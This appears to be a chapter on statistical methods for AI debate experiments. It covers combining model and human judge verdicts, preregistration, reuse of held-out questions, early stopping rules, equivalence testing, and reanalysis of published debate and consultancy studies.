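A team can check its model judges by sending a few variants from the top, middle and bottom of the model ranking to human judges. If it sends only the highly ranked variants, it won't learn whether the screen rejected any that work well with human judges. Adding one randomly chosen reject to each confirmation experiment would build up evidence on this over time.

Checking a model screen against human results takes a fair number of human judgments. Suppose the variants' true accuracies with human judges have a standard deviation of four points, and each variant gets 100 human judgments. Sampling error then has a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. Even a model screen that ranked the variants perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.67 with the human results. With five or six variants, the observed correlation could easily be near zero or near one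 by chance.

### Combining model verdicts with human ones

Model verdicts can also help in the confirmation stage. *Prediction-powered inference*, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and others published in 2023, uses a small set of human judgments to correct a large set of model judgments.

Suppose a team has 1,000 debate transcripts from one protocol. A model judges all of them and is right 70% of the time. People judge a random 100 and are right on 84, while the model is right on 72 of the same 100. Adding this 12-point gap to the model's overall 70% gives an estimate of 82% for human accuracy. The model's errors don't bias the estimate, because the gap comes from a random sample.

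The estimate is lower than the human sample's own 84% because that sample seems to have contained slightly easy debates. The model scored 72% on it and only 70% on the full set. How much the team should adjust for this depends on how closely the model's results track people's. A refinement of the method therefore gives the model's results a weight *λ*:

estimate = human accuracy on the sample − *λ* × (model accuracy on the sample − model accuracy on everything)

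The example used *λ* = 1. A weight of zero ignores the model. The best weight is the covariance between the human and model results divided by the variance of the model results, and the team can estimate it from the sample. With *n* human judgments, *N* transcripts and a correlation of *ρ* between the human and model results, the variance of the estimate is then the ordinary variance of *n* human judgments multiplied by 1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*). The effective number of human judgments is

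*n* / [1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*)]

The table applies this to the short list of three, which needed 343 human judgments per arm. It assumes that the model judges ten times as many transcripts as people do.

| Squared correlation, *ρ*² | What 100 human judgments are worth | Human judgments needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110 | 313 |
| 0.2 | 122 | 282 |
| 0.4 | 156 | 220 |
| 0.6 | 217 | 158 |
| 0.8 | 357 | 97 |

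Arawjo tested the method in simulations of 1,000 items with different kinds of data and model error. At a squared correlation of 0.4, the method made the human judgments as informative as a sample 1.57 times as large on average, and at least 1.36 times as large in every setting. At 0.6, the equivalent sample was about 2.3 times as large. At 0.2, the gain was only 6% in the worst setting. Arawjo recommends aiming for at least 0.4 and not using a model judge below 0.2. His software package, evalstats, applies the correction to nine common significance tests.

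A squared correlation of 0.4 is hard to reach for debate verdicts. If people are right in 84% of debates and the model in 74%, people would have to be right in about 98% of the debates the model gets right and only 45% of those it gets wrong. With 92% and 62% instead of 98% and 45%, which still looks like considerable agreement, the squared correlation would be 0.13 and the gain about 13%.

Extra transcripts about the same questions add little, so the method helps least when there are few questions. It suits protocols in which the judge reads a finished transcript. In interactive debate, each judge's questions change what the debaters write, so the human judge and the model judge don't evaluate the same debate.

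#### Why the correction is necessary

Analysing a model's verdicts as though they were human can give misleading results, even when the model agrees well with people. Arawjo gives a real example. Six language models scored 860 essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed fairly well with those of two human raters on a random 30 essays per topic. Weighted kappa, the usual measure of agreement, was 0.66, which researchers often describe as substantial. A test on the raw model scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another.

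With the correction, p rose to 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples of human-scored essays, and the corrected test found a difference in 5% of the samples.

In the simulations with five-point ratings, false positives were most common when agreement was very high, between about 0.8 and 0.9. A model that agrees closely with people adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one condition becomes statistically significant. For right-or-wrong data, higher agreement reduced the risk, but in one setting a kappa of 0.81 still came with a false-positive rate of about 37%. A debate experiment could produce a false positive in the same way if one variant led to longer speeches and the model judge was worse than people at spotting flaws in long speeches.

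The correction requires the team to choose the transcripts for human judging at random within each arm and to tune the model judge's prompt on other data. A prompt adjusted to match these human verdicts would make the model look more accurate than it is. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human judgments per condition, but the team needs far more than that to detect a ten-point difference in accuracy.

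### Writing the plan down first

A *preregistration* is a dated plan that researchers deposit, usually in a public registry, before they collect data. The right time to register a staged experiment is after the screen has produced the short list and before the first confirmation judgment. A team that registered before the screen would have to guess which variants would reach the confirmation stage.

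In the example, the plan would name the three variants, fix their prompts and model versions, and set the number of judgments for each arm. It would define judge accuracy as the main outcome and treat the three comparisons with consultancy as one family. It should also include rules for handling judges who answer too fast, debates that fail to finish, and questions whose answers later prove doubtful.

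The team can still explore the data afterwards for ideas to screen next. It can also change the plan for a good reason, such as a bug that shows judges the wrong answer, as long as it reports doing so.

Preregistration is less convincing when every judge is a model, because a team can run the whole experiment in an afternoon, see the result and then register the plan that produced it. Readers can't tell whether this has happened. To prevent it, a colleague outside the team could hold the confirmation questions and release them only after the team has registered its plan.

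### How held-out questions wear out

*Held-out* questions are ones the team sets aside while developing its variants. They are no longer held out once the team uses results on them to make decisions, even if nobody reads the questions.

Suppose a team tests a new version of its debate rules each month on the same 300 held-out questions. True accuracy is 75%, and none of the 12 new versions changes it. If the team always reports its best score so far, its results will plausibly look like gradual progress. After a year, the reported score will be about four points too high if verdicts under different versions are independent, and about three points too high if they have a correlation of 0.5.

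A team can sensibly reuse its screening questions as often as it likes and use each confirmation set only once. If different judges decide every question in all four arms, a confirmation needs about 343 questions, so a team with 1,000 suitable questions could keep 300 for screening and have enough for two confirmations. After each confirmation, the team can add the questions it used to the screening set.

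If there are too few new questions for this, the custodian can tell the team only whether a variant passed, withholding the scores and which questions it got wrong. The team then has less information for fitting the next variant to those questions. Repeated use still makes the questions a less reliable test, but more slowly.

Published questions also become less useful over time, because later models may see them in training. Khan and colleagues checked for this by asking model judges to answer without seeing a debate or the story. The judges were right 48% of the time, about what guessing would give. This check doesn't cover newer models, so a team using the same questions now should repeat it.

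Judges also become less suitable with reuse. People who have judged dozens of debates learn the debaters' habits, and variants that suit them may not suit beginners. Ideally, a team would recruit new judges for every confirmation. If training is expensive, it could recruit new people for half the places and check that the result doesn't come entirely from the experienced half.

### Stopping early

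Human judgments arrive slowly, so a team will want to look at the results before the experiment ends. If it tests for significance at each look and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, a useless variant gets several chances to pass by luck. Two equally spaced looks raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%, five raise it to about 14% and ten to about 19%. Because the looks share data, the rate rises more slowly than it would with separate experiments.

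*Group-sequential* designs allow a fixed number of looks at the data, with a stricter limit at each look so that the overall false-positive rate is still 5%. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same limit at every look, which for five looks is 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed starting with a very strict limit and relaxing it at later looks. The table shows their limits for one variant at 84% against a baseline at 74%, with 80% power.

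| Look | Judgments per arm so far | Limit in standard errors | Lead needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 4.56 | about 36 points |
| 2 | 106 | 3.23 | about 18 points |
| 3 | 159 | 2.63 | about 12 points |
| 4 | 212 | 2.28 | about 9 points |
| 5 | 265 | 2.04 | about 7 points |

An experiment without early looks needs 257 judgments per arm. The O'Brien-Fleming design needs at most 265. If the variant really adds ten points, the design uses about 210 on average, with roughly a third of experiments stopping by the third look and three-fifths by the fourth. If the variant does nothing, the average is about 262, only about five more than without early looks.

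Pocock's limits make very early stopping easier but require up to 316 judgments per arm. The average number of judgments per arm is about 205 if the variant adds ten points and about 308 if it does nothing. Since many of the variants a team tests in the confirmation stage may turn out to be useless, the O'Brien-Fleming limits are usually the better choice.

Neither set of limits shortens the tests of useless variants much, but the team can also drop any variant that is behind the baseline halfway through. This would end half of the comparisons in which the variant makes no difference. It would wrongly end only about 2% of those with a true ten-point gain, and most of those would have failed to reach significance anyway. Dropping a variant early can't create a false positive, so the other limits stay the same.

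An experiment that stops early usually overestimates the gain. To stop at the second look, a variant must lead by about 18 points, even if its true advantage is 10. The team should report that the experiment stopped early. Before relying on the size of the gain, it should use an estimate that corrects for early stopping or collect more data.

The limits also assume that each batch of judgments resembles the next, but the first 106 judgments per arm may come mostly from the fastest judges and a few debaters who were available in the first week. The team should schedule sessions in blocks, each with the same mix of judges, debaters and protocols, and analyze the results only at the end of a block. The standard errors in each analysis must also account for clustering.

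## What a finding of no difference can show

Many comparisons in a staged experiment will end without a significant difference. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the results would be unsurprising if the two arms were equal. They might be just as unsurprising if one arm were ten points better, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the variant has no effect.

Suppose judges are right 76% of the time under a new version of debate and 75% under the old one. With 100 judgments per arm, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −11 to +13 points. With 2,000 per arm, it runs from about −2 to +4. Neither difference is significant. The larger experiment rules out any gain above four points, but the smaller one leaves open the possibility that the new version is much better or much worse.

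If a paper gives only the difference and its p-value, a reader can often calculate the 95% confidence interval from them. Elasky and colleagues describe debate as having no effect for two of their five pairings of debater and judge. In one of these, debate led by 1.4 points with p = 0.23. That p-value means the difference was about 1.2 times its standard error, so the standard error was about 1.2 points and the interval runs from about −1 to +4. For a developer who would ignore a gain below five points, "no effect" is a fair summary. In the other pairing, the difference was −0.2 points with p = 0.93. Both numbers are rounded, which makes the calculation unreliable here because the standard error could be anything from about 1.6 to 3.1 points.

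### How an equivalence test works

To show that two arms are about equally accurate, a team must first choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference it is willing to ignore. It then tries to reject the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large, rather than the usual null hypothesis of no difference.

The usual method is the *two one-sided tests* procedure, or TOST, which *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) credits to a 1987 paper by Schuirmann. With a margin of ten points, the steps are:

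1. Test whether the data rule out debate being worse by ten points or more.
2. Test whether they rule out debate being better by ten points or more.
3. Declare the arms equivalent only if both tests succeed at the 5% level.

Each test is one-sided, so the observed difference must be at least 1.645 standard errors from the limit instead of 1.96. Both tests succeed exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −10 and +10. The team doesn't have to correct for running two tests, because it claims equivalence only if both succeed.

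A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to pass an equivalence test. With 10,000 judgments per arm, a two-point lead would be significant, and the arms would also be equivalent within five points. A small experiment often shows neither a significant difference nor equivalence, in which case the team has not learned much.

A team has to set the equivalence margin before seeing the data, because afterward it can always pick one just wide enough to contain its interval. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether a language model can stand in for a human annotator, bases the margin on how much human annotators vary among themselves. For a choice between protocols, the smallest difference worth detecting is a more natural margin. If that difference is five points, showing that two protocols are equivalent within ten points doesn't rule out a difference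 worth detecting.

### What it costs to exclude a difference

If both arms have a true accuracy of *p* and the margin is *m*, 80% power requires

*n* per arm = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

This formula uses 1.28 where the formula for detecting a difference uses 0.84. When the arms are truly equal, the observed difference can still fall too far from zero in either direction, so the 20% chance of failure splits into 10% on each side. In a normal distribution, 10% of values lie more than 1.28 standard errors above the mean. The table assumes 75% accuracy and independent judgments.

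| Size of difference | Judgments per arm to exclude it | Judgments per arm to detect a rise of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 81 | 47 |
| 10 points | 322 | 248 |
| 5 points | 1,285 | 1,091 |
| 2 points | 8,029 | 7,155 |

With 322 judgments per arm, the standard error is 3.4 points, and the arms pass only if the observed difference is below about 4.4 points. If the true difference is five points, which is well inside the margin, they pass only about 43% of the time.

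A team that wants to replace debate with a cheaper protocol may need only the first of the two tests, called a *non-inferiority* test, because the team has to show only that the cheaper protocol is not much worse. *AltRA-Test* (2026) uses a non-inferiority test to decide whether a language model can replace a human annotator, and adds a two-sided version for cases where labels more consistent than human ones would also be a problem. At 75% accuracy, a non-inferiority test requires 232 judgments per arm for a ten-point margin and 928 for a five-point margin.

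Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many test questions it takes to show that a compressed model is as accurate as the original. His formula uses 0.84 for both the one-sided and two-sided tests, which makes the number of questions it gives for the two-sided test too low. With 232 judgments per arm, two equally accurate protocols would pass the two-sided test only about 60% of the time.

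His main point still holds after this correction. In a paired design, the share of questions on which only one arm is right replaces 2*p*(1 − *p*) in the formula. If that share is 26%, excluding a ten-point difference takes 223 pairs, or 446 judgments instead of 644. Singh's compressed models typically disagreed with the originals on about 12% of questions, so pairing reduced the sample he needed by much more.

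Verdicts on two versions of the same debate can agree even more often. In the three pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged. The judge's accuracy on those questions therefore can't have changed by more than six points, regardless of the p-value.

### Two null results from 2022

Two early experiments with human judges reported that debate did not help. Both used questions from QuALITY, as the New York team did a year later.

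For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about a story. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotes from the story. The researchers then recruited 194 crowdworkers as judges and gave them 90 seconds with the whole story. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the quotes, and some also saw both the quotes and the arguments. Three people judged each question in each condition.

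Accuracy was about 67% with the story alone, 73% with the quotes added, and 71% with the quotes and the arguments. These averages are estimates, because the paper's appendix reports accuracy separately for three groups of questions and gives the approximate size of only one. The released data cover 1,472 questions, or about 4,400 judgments per condition. Adding the arguments changed accuracy by −2.6 points, with a 95% interval of about −4.5 to −0.8 if the judgments were independent. If clustering doubled the variance, the interval would be about −5 to 0.

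This study could exclude even a one-point benefit from the arguments, and its data lean towards slight harm. But choosing evidence is also part of a debater's job, and quotes and arguments together beat the story alone by about 3.4 points (1.5 to 5.3 if the judgments were independent). So whether debate helped depends on whether the baseline includes the debaters' quotes.

The same team suspected that arguments written independently of each other were too weak a form of debate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added counter-arguments. They hired 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and gave them five minutes with the story for each judgment. Judges could also abstain. When the incentive to abstain was weak, they gave the correct answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with arguments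 and counter-arguments.

The paper doesn't report how many judgments these percentages rest on, so the interval has to be an estimate. The degrees of freedom in its statistical tests imply that the analysis covered 13 judges. The width of the interval then depends on how much the effect of the arguments varied from judge to judge:

| Standard deviation of the effect across judges | 95% interval for the average effect |
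|---|---|
| 5 points | −5 to +1 |
| 10 points | −8 to +4 |
| 15 points | −11 to +7 |

The middle row is probably closest, because the paper's bonus calculations assume 200 responses per judge, which may mean about 50 questions per condition. Luck alone would then produce a standard deviation of about nine points, and the study could exclude a five-point benefit but not a three-point one. It could exclude a ten-point benefit in all three rows.

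#### Why later positive results don't contradict them

The ten-point lead in the New York experiment looks like a contradiction, but that experiment measured something else.

| | 2022 studies | New York experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge could read | The whole story, for 90 seconds or five minutes | Only the debaters' quotes |
| Baseline | Story and quotes, no arguments | A consultant who was wrong half the time |
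| Arguments | Written in advance, one or two turns | Live, with questions from the judge |
| Judges | Crowdworkers and freelancers | Mostly competitive debaters |

Arguments help a judge less when the judge can search the story and check an answer directly. Elasky and colleagues, reviewing this research, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. The result also depends on the baseline. A dishonest consultant can make judges less accurate than they would have been alone, so debate can beat consultancy without being any better than no arguments.

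These explanations are plausible, but all four rows changed at once, so nobody can tell from these experiments which change mattered most. Finding out would take an experiment that varies only the judge's access to the story.

The two papers also differ in how broad their conclusions are. In the single-turn paper, Parrish and colleagues warned that their study was limited in scope and not strong evidence against debate in general. The abstract of the two-turn paper concludes that for reading comprehension questions "debate is not a helpful format". The data supported that conclusion only for these arguments and for judges who had access to the story. The New York experiment used the same kind of question and showed why the broader wording was risky.

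### The AI debaters in New York

Michael and colleagues also ran sessions in which GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. The paper's introduction reports "no difference between debate and consultancy", but the results section says more carefully that the team did not detect a significant difference.

The difference is −2 points, with a 95% interval from about −14.5 to +10.5. This interval includes, though only just, the ten-point benefit that the team found with human debaters, as well as the ten-point gap that Khan and colleagues later found with other AI debaters. Any clustering would widen it. The 90% interval runs from −12.5 to +8.5 and so extends below −10, which means the result fails an equivalence test with a ten-point margin. With about 80 sessions per arm, such a test has 80% power only if the margin is around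 19 points.

The experiment doesn't establish that debate helps with human experts but not with GPT-4. That is a claim about an interaction, and the two gaps differ by 12 points with a standard error of about 8 (p ≈ 0.15). The paper's abstract makes the related claim that more skilled debaters raise accuracy under debate and lower it under consultancy. Accuracy rose from 78% to 84% under debate and fell from 80% to 74% under consultancy, but neither change is close to significant.

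There are better reasons to think that debate with GPT-4 helped judges little more than consultancy did. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human experts did, and it often repeated quotes. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right in 87% of those consultancies, compared with 74% of those where it defended the right answer. If judges can already tell when a lone consultant is wrong, an opponent can add little. This would explain a small true difference, but it applies to GPT-4 as the team prompted it in 2023, and a more deceptive model could change the result.

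### Whether the benefit carries over to related questions

Carro and colleagues used a null result as positive evidence. In the arm with a related subtopic, for example, a participant might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flights, then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had corrected a general belief that supersonic aircraft never worked, the answer about the accident should improve too.

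Final accuracy was 58.4% in this arm and 57.6% among people who answered about the debated subtopic. The difference was −0.8 points, with an interval from −15.0 to +13.3. Carro and colleagues note that the interval is wide and centred around zero, and they take this as a sign that debate's benefit transfers.

Before any debate, people were right about 48.5% of the time. If nothing had transferred, those asked about a related subtopic should have scored about the same, nine points below the people asked about the debated one. A nine-point gap is inside the interval, so the comparison fits both complete transfer and no transfer. The interval is centred near zero because the two percentages happen to be close, as it would be in any experiment.

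The accuracy on related subtopics is better evidence by itself. It was about ten points above the 48.5%, with an interval of roughly −2 to +22, which suggests transfer but does not establish it. The paper's introduction compares this accuracy with the same people's 50.6% before the debate, but that figure comes from a different question. Nobody answered the question on related subtopics before the debate, so the experiment has no direct baseline for it.

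An equivalence test would need a margin of about five points, and about 1,670 people per arm, to show that most of the benefit transfers. A study could instead use a control group that answers the second question without reading a debate. Detecting a rise from 48.5% to 58.5% would then take about 387 people per arm, but it would show only that some of the benefit transfers.

### Wording and publishing a null result

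A null result should be reported with its estimate, its interval and the size of benefit the interval excludes. For the AI arms in New York, a team could write: "Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference of −2 points (95% interval −14.5 to +10.5). The experiment was too small to exclude a ten-point benefit." For a more precise experiment, the second sentence might be "Any benefit is probably below four points." Phrases such as "no effect" and "debate does not help" are best kept for results that pass an equivalence test, and even then the paper should state the margin, the baseline and what the judge could see.

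Readers may prefer a different margin from the team's, so *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports the smallest margin at which each comparison would pass, alongside its team's chosen margin of five points. One pair of systems passed at five points, another only at seven and a third only at twelve. A reader who cares about a three-point difference can see that the last two comparisons don't rule one out.

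The individual judgments matter more than any summary. Singh examined 16 public claims that a compressed model matched its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or question-by-question results for the tasks behind the claim. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the outcome of every question in each condition but did not link the questions across conditions, so it could not run a paired test and called its own equivalence claim "suggestive". A debate team should publish its full session records with all their identifiers, along with the judges' stated probabilities, the transcripts and the number of sessions it excluded.

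With this information, later researchers can combine small experiments. The simplest method weights each estimate by one divided by its squared standard error. Suppose a second experiment like the AI arms in New York finds a lead of 4 points for debate, with a standard error of 4. Its 95% interval runs from about −4 to +12, so neither experiment excludes a ten-point benefit. Pooling them gives a lead of 2.3 points with an interval from about −4 to +9, which excludes that benefit. This average makes sense only if the experiments compare the same things, so it would be a mistake to pool the 2022 studies with the New York ones. Teams must also publish their null results, because if only significant results appear, the pooled estimate will be too high however many experiments it includes.
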